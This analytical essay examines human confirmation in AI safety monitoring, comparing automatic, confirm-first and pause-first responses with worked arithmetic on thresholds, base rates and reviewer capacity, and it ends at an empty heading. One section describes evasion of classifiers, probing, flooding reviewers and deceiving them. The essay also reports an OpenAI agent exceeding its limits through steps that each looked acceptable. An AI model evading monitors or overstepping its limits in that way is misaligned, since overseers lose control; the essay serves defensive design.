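# Human Confirmation Before Automated Responses in AI Safety Systems, and Its Value Against Adversaries

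## How alarms, responses and human confirmation fit together

Companies that run large AI models also run software that monitors them for dangerous use. The software checks what users type and what the model answers, and lately also what AI agents do (an agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, sometimes for days). When an input, an account or an action looks dangerous, the software raises an alarm. The response is whatever the software or staff then do about it. Software may block the answer or close the account, or staff may call the police or take the model out of service. Human confirmation is a rule that a person must agree that the alarm is real before the response happens.

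Human confirmation is attractive because classifiers make mistakes, a wrong response can cut off an innocent customer, and a person may see context that the software lacks. But reviewers are slow and few, and any danger continues while they decide. The value of confirmation also depends on what the system guards against. A factory safety system deals with equipment faults, while an AI service deals with people who study its alarms, and sometimes it has to respond to its own model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI staff paused access to an internal model that had acted outside its limits.

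### One alarm from start to finish

Azure OpenAI gives businesses access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the service handles suspicious requests. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort content into categories, rates the severity of any harmful content in the prompt and the answer.

Most classifiers of this kind produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a request that scores 0.83 raises an alarm, while one that scores 0.79 goes through without a reviewer seeing it. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of real attacks that the classifier catches) and the number of false alarms (alarms about something harmless). OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running agents deliberately conservative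 and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

Microsoft uses additional software to assess a customer's behaviour over time, rather than relying on single scores. The software considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get a model to drop its safety rules, make a high abuse score more likely. By default, another AI model then does the review, though it may check only a sample of what the classifiers flag. If this automated reviewer is unavailable or not confident enough, a Microsoft employee may look at the case and confirm or correct the classification.

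Once the review has confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers may lose access if they do not fix it, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. The case then closes unless somebody reopens it. OpenAI takes appeals from people who have lost their accounts, and its *Why did I receive a warning about my account* asks them for the dates of any suspected compromise. This makes sense because the account's owner may be the victim of whoever set off the alarm.

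Some Azure customers have no person anywhere in this chain, because those with very sensitive data can apply to have human review switched off. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate, but doesn't say by how much.

Companies' publications make it hard to tell how often a person reviews an alarm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained personnel assess an account or conversation once software has flagged it, but its *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the team "may" review flagged content. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that experts review content only when a classifier flags it. Reviewers in that position can dismiss false alarms but cannot find what the classifier missed.

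How useful the reviewer is also depends on the base rate and review capacity. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, which is presumably tiny in a service with millions of ordinary users. Review capacity is the number of alarms that people can examine properly in a given time. Five reviewers who spend ten minutes on each alarm can examine 240 in an eight-hour day, and any further alarms wait until the next day, however serious they are.

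### Halts, escalations and deployment changes

An everyday example of a halt is a chatbot declining to answer because software has blocked the reply. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a blocked response as the usual result when its tools detect a problem, with account bans reserved for a very limited set of circumstances. Halts can also be much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that the largest planned run was still on hold.

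An escalation passes the alarm to other people or to the authorities. When ChatGPT users appear to be planning to hurt someone, software routes the conversation to a small trained team, according to a company statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. An operator can easily undo a blocked answer but not a police visit, which is a fair reason to want a person's judgement first.

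A deployment change means releasing, updating, restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a model or other software. OpenAI made two such changes with its long-running model. It withdrew internal access, then restored it on a limited basis after building new tests and a new monitor.

### Four arrangements, and what silence does in each

An operator can combine software and people in four main ways.

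| Arrangement | What happens at the alarm | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software carries out the response. Nobody decides first. | The response stands, right or wrong. |
| Confirm-first | Software notifies a person and waits. | Nothing happens. The suspected danger continues. |
| Pause-first | Software stops the activity until a person clears or upholds the alarm. | The activity stays stopped. |
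| Automatic, with review afterwards | Software carries out the response and lists it for a person to check. | The response stands, and any mistake goes uncorrected. |

The blocked chatbot reply is automatic, and the referral to police is confirm-first. OpenAI's new monitor is pause-first. It can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who examines the agent's actions and lets it continue if the monitor was wrong. Microsoft's healthcare agent service responds automatically, with review afterwards through a portal where staff can see and unblock blocked users.

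An alarm can go unanswered because the reviewer is asleep, has 240 alarms ahead of this one, or muted the notifications last month. If no one responds, pause-first and review-afterwards both leave the halt in place, but they put different pressure on people. The owner of a paused session wants it back and will chase a decision, while a wrongly blocked user can stay on a list for as long as no one opens it.

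The effect of pause-first also depends on how long the pause lasts and who can end it. If the session resumes automatically after an hour when nobody responds, the pause only delays the danger. In OpenAI's design, the decision to resume belongs to the user, who set the agent's task and presumably wants it finished. A security team reviewing the same alert would have less at stake in the result.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers. Their scale had ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised this by splitting a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing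 it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation.

In AI safety systems, software nearly always gathers the information and does most of the analysis, so the four arrangements differ in how a response is chosen and carried out. Confirm-first is at level 5, where the computer acts on its own suggestion if the person approves. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time, would be a fifth arrangement. Review afterwards fits level 7, where the computer acts and then tells the person. Fully automatic responses range from level 7 to level 10, depending on whether anyone finds out. In pause-first, the stop is at level 7 and the verdict is at level 5 or below.

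### Saying no to an agent and saying no to an alarm

The scale ranks how much the computer does without human help. It leaves out whether doing nothing is safe, which matters more for security.

Confirm-first resembles the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an AI agent's action, such as deleting a folder or sending an email, before it runs. OpenAI describes this as a common control, in which software blocks actions that the rules forbid and asks the user about sensitive ones. Both designs sit at level 5, and people call both "human in the loop", but they differ in what happens without approval. If the user refuses a permission prompt or never sees it, the agent does not act, whereas if a reviewer rejects an alarm under confirm-first or never sees it, the suspected attack continues.

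A tired employee who clicks "yes" to every permission prompt lets every dangerous action through, which makes the control worthless. If the same employee confirms every alarm, the system behaves like an automatic one with a delay. It still stops real attacks, but false alarms also do their damage. An employee who clicks "no" to everything makes an agent that needs permission useless and harmless, but also prevents an alarm system from ever responding to an attack.

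Evidence about permission prompts does not automatically apply to confirm-first designs, or the reverse. If people approve too readily, permission prompts let through actions they should block, while confirm-first designs mostly produce wrongful halts. The distinction also applies to deployment changes. Requiring a person to sign off before a new model is released works like a permission prompt, because a refusal prevents the release. Requiring a person to sign off before a dangerous model is withdrawn works like confirm-first, because a refusal leaves the model running.

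### Who is on the other side

Some outside users practise evasion, shaping a request or an action so that the classifier raises no alarm. Every arrangement in the table does equally badly against successful evasion, because each starts with an alarm. Attackers often probe the system first, sending repeated attempts and learning from its reactions what it catches. An instant block gives them a clear reaction to learn from. But repeated attempts leave traces, which is why Microsoft counts recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. This helps as long as the attempts all come from one customer.

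Flooding means deliberately causing many false alarms, and its effect depends on the arrangement. Under confirm-first, the false alarms occupy the reviewers, so a real attack continues while its alarm waits in the queue. An automatic response has no review queue to fill, but if the attacker can make innocent people's activity look suspicious, the software will halt it. Pause-first has the same problem and also creates a queue of people waiting to have their pauses lifted.

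Another attacker targets the human reviewer. The alarm works, but the attacker uses a plausible story about a school project or an authorised security test to persuade the reviewer to dismiss it. Taking the person out of the process removes this weakness, though an AI reviewer has a similar one.

The last adversary is an AI agent that acts outside its limits, which need not be hostile. OpenAI attributes its model's behaviour to persistence in pursuing the user's goal. Such an agent is already inside the operator's systems and works faster than anyone can read. When a prompt or a pause appears, the user may have to rely mainly on the agent's own account of what it is doing. OpenAI also found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result no one would have approved. A user who answers permission prompts one at a time can miss this, so the company's new monitor follows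 the whole sequence.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated judgement without checking it against other evidence. It leads people to act on false alarms because the computer raised them, and to overlook real problems because the computer did not flag them. The first error undermines the reviewer's main job, which is to reject false alarms. The second error matters when the software marks a case as probably harmless and the reviewer dismisses it for that reason.

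In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Azure's review process similarly gives the employee the cases the automated reviewer could not resolve.

Those are hard cases, and the person who gets them may be out of practice. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine run well may be a beginner again on the day it fails, when the job takes more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand what is happening. In manually run plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly acts on minimal information. A reviewer who opens an alarm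 about a stranger's conversation is in much the same position.

Asking people simply to watch doesn't help either. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They could easily press a "confirm" button without noticing what they are confirming.

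Some of Bainbridge's argument applies only loosely to AI services. She grants that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and a reviewer at a large AI company may see dozens a day. With a low base rate of attacks, though, most of that practice is on harmless cases, and skilled attacks remain rare. Her paper is also a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't consider adversaries. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (Baxter et al., 2012) reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It too is a critical reflection, with no measurements of its own.

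Bainbridge argued that shutdown should be automatic when it is simple and inexpensive. She considered manual shutdown usable only where the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if nobody can provide one and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Blocking a single chatbot answer is among the simplest and least expensive kinds of shutdown. Cutting off a hospital's account, or stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's database, is closer to her example of an aircraft in the air, which has to be stabilised because it cannot just stop.

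## Theory: what confirmation does to missed attacks and false alarms

A confirm-first system stops an attack only if the classifier raises an alarm and a reviewer upholds it. Its detection rate is therefore the share of attacks the classifier catches multiplied by the share of those alarms the reviewer upholds. If the classifier catches 70% of attacks and the reviewer upholds 90% of the real alarms, the system stops 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of attacks. The reviewer can uphold at most 100% of real alarms, so at a fixed threshold confirmation can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged.

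False alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the classifier raises an alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests and the reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of those alarms, only 0.005% of harmless requests end in a halt. Confirmation reduces wrongful halts but also lowers detection somewhat. This trade-off can be worthwhile, because an operator with fewer wrongful halts can tolerate a more sensitive threshold.

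Doctors face the same problem when they combine tests. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compares treating a patient only if both tests are positive with treating a patient if either is. The "either" rule raises detection. In an AI service, a person would also read everything the classifier let through, which at these rates would catch 97% of attacks. But the person would have to read nearly every request, and would wrongly halt about one harmless request in twenty. Under the "both" rule, the order of the tests changes the cost but not the accuracy. The software goes first because the cost is lower when the first test is cheaper and gives fewer positive results.

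### A million requests and a hundred attacks

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. The operator can choose a strict threshold, which raises an alarm on 70% of attacks and 0.01% of harmless requests, or a sensitive one, which raises an alarm on 95% and 0.1%. A reviewer then upholds 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. These figures are invented, and real reviewers' catch rates vary with the task. The calculation also counts an attack as caught no matter how long the reviewer takes.

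| Threshold and response | Attacks caught | Wrongful halts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, automatic | 70 | about 100 | none |
| Strict, confirm-first | 63 | 5 | about 170 |
| Sensitive, automatic | 95 | about 1,000 | none |
| Sensitive, confirm-first | 85.5 | 50 | about 1,095 |

An operator who hires reviewers can change the threshold at the same time, so the useful comparison is between the strict automatic system and the sensitive confirm-first one. The confirm-first system catches 15.5 more attacks and causes half as many wrongful halts. It requires about 1,095 reviews a day, which at ten minutes each would take 23 people working eight-hour days.

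Confirmation still misses 9.5 more attacks than the sensitive automatic system, but it spares 950 harmless requests, or 100 for each additional attack missed. An operator who would rather halt 100 harmless requests than miss one attack would do better without the reviewer. That preference may be reasonable if halting means blocking a chatbot reply, but it is much harder to defend if it means closing an account. At the strict threshold, the reviewer spares only about 14 harmless requests for each additional attack missed, because there are far fewer false alarms to remove.

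### Why most alarms are false

Even with the strict classifier, most alarms are false. Only 70 of its 170 alarms (41%) are real, and at the sensitive threshold only 95 of 1,095 (about 9%) are. Because there are 10,000 harmless requests for every attack, a classifier that wrongly flags just one harmless request in a thousand still raises ten false alarms per attack.

People tend to overlook this when they judge probabilities by intuition, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He used Bayes' theorem, which gives the share of alarms that are real as

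(base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, producing 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every break-in. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits such a system.

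He also compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. Those results are from the 1990s, so we can learn little from them about today's classifiers, but the arithmetic still applies to any service where attacks are rare.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when most alarms are false, acting on every one is costly, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. Confirmation helps because the reviewer starts from a much better base rate than the classifier did. At the sensitive threshold, about one alarm in 12 is real, compared with one request in 10,000. After review, 85.5 of the 135.5 upheld alarms are real, or 63%. Without the classifier, the same reviewer would have to read all the traffic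 and, by wrongly condemning 5% of harmless cases, would halt about 50,000 innocent requests a day.

### Too few reviewers

Now suppose the service can do only 200 reviews a day and the reviewers take alarms in random order. At the sensitive threshold they open 18% of the alarms. About 17 of those are real, and the reviewers uphold about 16 of them. They never open another 78 real alarms, so under confirm-first the system does not respond to those attacks.

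At the strict threshold, the same team could have examined all 170 alarms and stopped 63 attacks. With the more sensitive classifier, the team stops three-quarters fewer attacks, even though the classifier flags more of them. An attacker can deliberately create the same shortage of review capacity by flooding the team with alarms.

Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first recovers most of the loss. The team would review the 170 alarms that pass the strict threshold, then use its remaining 30 reviews on the next highest. It would stop about 64 attacks in total, hardly more than with the strict threshold alone. The added sensitivity helps very little until there are people to review the additional alarms.

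*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals and public services where software flags people for scarce help. If staff choose at random among the people who come forward, low-value cases take places from high-value ones. The best policy depends on whether flags are the only source of cases. If they are, the operator should flag just enough of the highest-scoring cases to fill the available places.

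If people also make requests without being flagged, it can be better to flag more people than capacity allows. In one of their examples, 100 people compete for 20 places, and flagging the top 20 produces 20 requests. Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests and a slightly better result, because flagged people make up more of the pool staff choose from. An AI service whose reviewers handle both alarms and reports from the public could be in this position, but only if it cannot sort the cases by urgency.

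The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues used data from eight New York hospitals to simulate a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one would have given. Their model counts patients served and has no adversary, so the 40% figure does not apply to attacks on an AI service.

### Setting the threshold for the pair

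Engineers usually tune an alarm by itself, looking for the best balance between its detections and its false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) and much older work on control rooms give reasons to tune it together with the person who receives it.

The older work uses signal detection theory, which describes any noisy detector by two separate properties. Sensitivity is how well it can tell danger from normal activity, and the threshold is how much evidence it needs before it reports danger. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and a human operator in a factory, cockpit or power plant as two such detectors, whose noise partly overlaps. They found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the human's strategy interacted with the alarm's threshold, and they expected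 large gains from setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload.

Their analysis implies a limit on how sensitive an alarm should be. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarise it as showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Frequent false alarms produce the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly or stop responding. Axelsson expected the same of security staff and thought that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He admitted that no one had tested this in computer security, and relied on studies of power stations and other industrial plants.

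This is a problem for the worked example, which assumes that the reviewer stays equally good when the share of false alarms rises from 59% to 91%. The sensitive confirm-first system catches more attacks than the strict automatic one only if the reviewer upholds at least 74% of real alarms, since 74% of 95 is about 70. It avoids causing more wrongful halts only if the reviewer upholds no more than 10% of false alarms. The example assumes rates of 90% and 5%, which leaves some room for decline, but a bored reviewer could still miss these limits.

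Turan simulated a decline of this kind. He took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, about two-thirds of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block, and sent some to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. With a reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 cases, the best share to review rose to 72%.

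As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from his assumption about fatigue, and he did not measure real reviewers. The result also concerns permission prompts, where the dangerous mistake is to approve too much. Turan's curve applies to confirm-first systems only if fatigue makes people dismiss alarms, as the cry-wolf effect would predict.

### When the classifier and the reviewer are fooled by the same cases

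The product rule is exact as long as the operator measures the reviewer on the alarms the classifier raises. It can be very inaccurate if the reviewer's 90% and 5% come from somewhere else, such as a training exercise with randomly chosen requests, because multiplying those figures assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make mistakes independently. Böttcher and Felder make this assumption for medical tests because it simplifies the mathematics, and note that real test results may be correlated.

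At the sensitive threshold, correlation between the classifier and the reviewer has little effect on detection. If the classifier catches 95 of the 100 attacks and the reviewer would recognise 90 of the 100, then both would detect between 85 and 90 of them. The product rule gives 85.5, which is close to the bottom of that range.

The number of wrongful halts is far less certain. The reviewer would wrongly condemn 5% of all harmless requests, or about 50,000, and the classifier raises only 1,000 false alarms. Those 50,000 requests could include all of the false alarms or none of them, so there could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 wrongful halts, while the product rule predicts 50. The high end is more worrying. A novelist asking how a character might poison someone looks suspicious to software and, for the same reasons, to a person who sees only that conversation. If the reviewer wrongly upholds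 30% of the false alarms, there will be 300 wrongful halts a day, three times as many as under the strict automatic system.

A sensitive threshold also helps less if the reviewer and the classifier tend to miss the same kinds of attack. Lowering the threshold flags 25 more attacks, but these were less obvious to the classifier and may be less obvious to the reviewer too. If the reviewer still confirms 63 of the 70 plain attacks, they need to recognise at least 7 of the 25 subtle ones (28%) for the confirm-first system to match the 70 that the strict automatic system catches. If they dismiss all 25, the lower threshold adds to their workload without catching any more attacks.

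Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people. Their participants worked with an automatic alarm to spot abnormal states while also doing a tracking task. The person's information was sometimes independent of the alarm's and sometimes overlapped with it partly or completely. The more it overlapped, the worse the pair became at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when the overlap was large, a condition they thought was closer to real life.

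Giving the reviewer information the classifier didn't have should therefore help more than asking the reviewer to look harder at the same text. That information could be the account's history or the customer's explanation of what they were doing. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first is likely to be a poor substitute, since it will probably make many of the same mistakes.

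### Acting on some alarms and reviewing others

Under a two-threshold policy, software can act immediately on alarms with the highest scores, send those with middle scores to a reviewer and ignore the rest. Medicine has had a version of this policy since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* advised doctors to withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely, treat without testing when it is very likely, and test in between. A review, like a medical test, is useful only if its result could change the decision.

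The two thresholds follow from comparing the three options. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a real attack, *B* the benefit of stopping an attack, *W* the harm of a wrongful halt and *r* the cost of a review. The reviewer upholds a share *h* of real alarms and a share *g* of false ones. On average:

- ignoring the case is worth 0;
- acting automatically is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*W*;
- reviewing it is worth *phB* − (1 − *p*)*gW* − *r*.

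Review becomes better than ignoring the case once *p* passes the lower threshold:

lower threshold = (*gW* + *r*) ÷ (*gW* + *hB*)

Automatic action becomes better than review once *p* passes the upper one:

upper threshold = ((1 − *g*)*W* − *r*) ÷ ((1 − *g*)*W* + (1 − *h*)*B*)

Böttcher and Felder give the same formulas for a medical test that has a cost. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives them step by step for a free test.

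Suppose that stopping an attack is worth 20 times the harm of a wrongful halt, and that the burden of a review equals a tenth of that harm. With the same reviewer as before, the lower threshold is a 0.8% chance of a real attack, and the upper one is 29%. Alarms that pass the strict threshold are real 41% of the time, so on average software should act on them without waiting. Of the 925 alarms between the strict and sensitive thresholds, 25 (2.7%) are real, so all 925 should go to the reviewer. Below the sensitive threshold, only five of almost a million requests are attacks, so the operator should let those requests through.

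This two-threshold policy catches 92.5 attacks a day, with 145 wrongful halts and 925 reviews. The confirm-first system, which confirms every alarm at the sensitive threshold, catches 85.5, with 50 wrongful halts and 1,095 reviews. The two-threshold policy is worth about 1,610 units a day, where one unit is the harm of one wrongful halt. The confirm-first system is worth about 1,550, the strict automatic system 1,300, and the sensitive automatic system 900.

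The two-threshold policy also works much better when reviewers are scarce. If the team can do only 200 reviews and picks them at random from the middle group, the service still catches about 75 attacks, compared with 16 under the confirm-first system with the same team. This is because software has already handled the 70 most obvious ones.

The right thresholds depend on the response as well as the classifier. If a wrongful halt does as much harm as stopping an attack does good, which might be true of sending police to someone's home, the upper threshold rises to 90% and the lower one to about 6%. The 41% alarms that justified an automatic block now need human review, and the 2.7% alarms don't justify even that. If stopping an attack instead does 20 times as much good as a wrongful halt does harm, no alarm is worth reviewing when a review is more than about 0.8 times as bad as a wrongful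 halt. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time may well be a greater loss than one user's annoyance at a blocked reply, which is a good reason for services to block replies automatically.

People who set such thresholds by intuition may choose values far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues report that, according to calculations, doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis once its probability reaches around 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. The calculations may also leave out things the doctors were right to consider. An operator who dreads wrongly closing a customer's account could similarly set the upper threshold too high.

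Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated two-threshold policies to measure how much each additional review contributes. They generated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They scored each pair by F1, which combines the share of positive decisions that are correct with the detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect system. With reviewers examining 20% of cases, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93, and further review brought diminishing gains. A little review removed most false positives, but detection improved more slowly because missed cases were spread through the lower scores.

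The same pattern is more extreme in the worked example. If a person reviews everything, they find one attack per 2.7 alarms in the first 170 reviews and one per 41 in the next 925. Below the sensitive threshold, they would have to read about 222,000 requests to find each further attack.

Muric and Minton's 20% review rate should not serve as a target for an AI service. About half of the cases in their simulation were positive, and a service with a million requests a day would need 200,000 daily reviews to match that rate. Muric and Minton also assumed that reviewers are always right and that scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases scored 0.3 really are positive. When they applied the method to scores from their own record-matching software, F1 passed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. But they had no correct answers to check against, so that F1 estimate also depends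 on the scores being calibrated.

They also worked out which cases are most worth reviewing. If both kinds of error are equally bad, these are the cases with a score of 0.5, where an attack and a false alarm are equally likely. If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as a wrongful halt, they are the cases with about a 5% chance of being real, where acting and ignoring are equally good. A team under a two-threshold policy should therefore focus on alarms that are probably false. Under confirm-first, the team should start with the highest scores, because the software won't act on those until the team confirms them.

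## Theory: when waiting for a person costs more than a wrongful stop

The calculations so far count an attack as caught however long the reviewer takes. But an agent that is copying a customer database may finish before anyone opens the alarm. Once delay counts, pause-first can do better than confirm-first, even when the same person reviews the alarm and reaches the same verdict. Four quantities determine which is better:

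- *p* is the probability that the alarm is real;
- *m* is the reviewer's miss rate, the share of real alarms they wrongly dismiss;
- *L* is the damage an attack does during the review if nothing stops it;
- *H* is the cost of pausing harmless activity for the same time.

If the alarm is real and the reviewer upholds it, pausing first avoids *L*. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses it, the attack resumes and does its damage anyway, so the pause achieves nothing. If the alarm is false, the pause costs *H* whatever the reviewer decides. Pausing first is therefore better when

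*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*H*

### Fast harm, slow harm and costly pauses

Suppose 5% of alarms are real, the reviewer misses 10% of the real ones, an attack does 1,000 units of harm during a ten-minute review, and a pause does 5 units of harm to an innocent user. On average, pausing before the review prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45 units of harm per alarm and causes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Pausing first would still be worthwhile if only one alarm in 180 were real.

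The answer reverses if the harm is slow or the pause is expensive:

| Case | *L* | *H* | Damage prevented per alarm | Cost of pauses per alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast harm, cheap pause | 1,000 | 5 | 45 | 4.75 | Pause-first |
| Slow harm, cheap pause | 10 | 5 | 0.45 | 4.75 | Confirm-first |
| Fast harm, costly pause | 1,000 | 100 | 45 | 95 | Confirm-first |

Someone who uses a chatbot to write fake product reviews over several weeks does little extra harm in ten minutes, so the operator can wait for a person to confirm the alarm. An agent that schedules a hospital's operations might do a lot of harm in ten minutes, but stopping it is also disruptive, and most alarms about it are false.

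The reviewer's skill affects this choice less than one might expect. Even if the reviewer missed half of all real attacks, pausing first would still gain 25 units per alarm, against the same loss of 4.75.

The length of the review matters only if the damage from an attack and the harm from the pause don't grow in proportion. If both grow steadily, a review that takes twice as long doubles both sides of the inequality. But a theft may be complete within ten minutes, while an innocent user loses half a unit for every minute of the pause. Pausing before the review then stops being worthwhile once reviews take longer than about 95 minutes, which could easily happen when the queue is long.

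The inequality also assumes that a pause stops all the damage. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a hypothetical AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. If a pause prevented only a tenth of the damage in the first case, it would prevent 4.5 units of loss per alarm but cause 4.75, so the operator would do slightly better to wait.

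Another assumption is that the reviewer judges equally well under both arrangements. Pressure from the owner of a paused session could lead the reviewer to dismiss more real alarms. If an unstopped attack does 10,000 units of damage in total, pausing first would lose its whole advantage once that pressure raised the miss rate from 10% to just over 18%.

### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an alarm, the outcome depends on the default, however skilled the reviewer is. Suppose an unanswered real alarm leads to the full loss of 10,000 units under confirm-first, and an unanswered false alarm leads to a loss of 100 units under pause-first. If an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, the average loss from leaving it unanswered is 500 units under confirm-first and 95 under pause-first.

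An operator could also combine the two by letting the activity continue during review and stopping it if nobody answers by a deadline. The next table assumes that one alarm in five goes unanswered and that an attack does 1,000 units of damage before the deadline. It leaves out the harm from false alarms that a reviewer wrongly upholds.

| Arrangement | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Confirm-first, reviewer misses 10% of real attacks | 176 |
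| Confirm-first, reviewer misses none | 140 |
| Confirm-first with a deadline, reviewer misses 10% | 105 |
| Pause-first, reviewer misses 10% | 63 |

Making the reviewer perfect saves 36 units per alarm, while adding a deadline saves 71 and pausing first saves 113. The deadline saves more than a perfect reviewer only if people fail to answer more than about 11% of alarms. For pausing first, the threshold is about 1%, because it also reduces damage when people do answer.

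Stopping is sometimes the wrong default. If leaving the activity stopped caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the loss under pause-first when nobody responds would be 950, and the operator should let the activity continue. That operator would benefit more from having a second person on call than from changing the default.

Aircraft designers already use a version of the deadline. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a system that stops combat aircraft from flying into the ground. The computer first warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if the pilot manoeuvres hard enough, but it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts, with a 30-minute limit.

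Inagaki also reports a simulation he did with Furukawa and Niwa of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They compared software that waited for approval, software that acted unless the operator vetoed it in time, and software that acted and then informed the operator. On average, the version with the veto finished fastest, and the version that acted and then informed put the least mental load on the operator.

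### Responses that nobody can undo

A pause does little harm partly because someone can lift it, but dismissing an alarm afterwards does not undo a police visit or restore someone's only copy of their data. The innocent person suffers the full harm even if a review beforehand would have taken only a minute.

Let *R* be the harm from an irreversible wrongful response. With the figures above, acting before any review saves 45 units per alarm on attacks the reviewer would have confirmed and 50 on attacks they would have missed. It also harms innocent people whom the reviewer would have cleared. If the reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of false alarms, such cases make up 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all alarms. Confirmation is therefore better when *R* exceeds about 105 units, a little over a tenth of the damage an attack does during the review. The harm from a wrongful police visit could well exceed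 that.

This is the strongest case for confirming first, but it weakens when someone's life is at risk, because *L* is then also very large. The sensible remedy is to have a reviewer who can answer within minutes at any hour.

Often the operator can split the response. Software suspends the account and preserves the records immediately, and a person later decides whether to take irreversible steps, such as deleting data or calling the police. The inequality then applies to the suspension. Even a suspension has lasting effects if it causes the customer to miss a deadline, so the operator should include those effects in *H*.

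### Reactors, take-offs, markets and missiles

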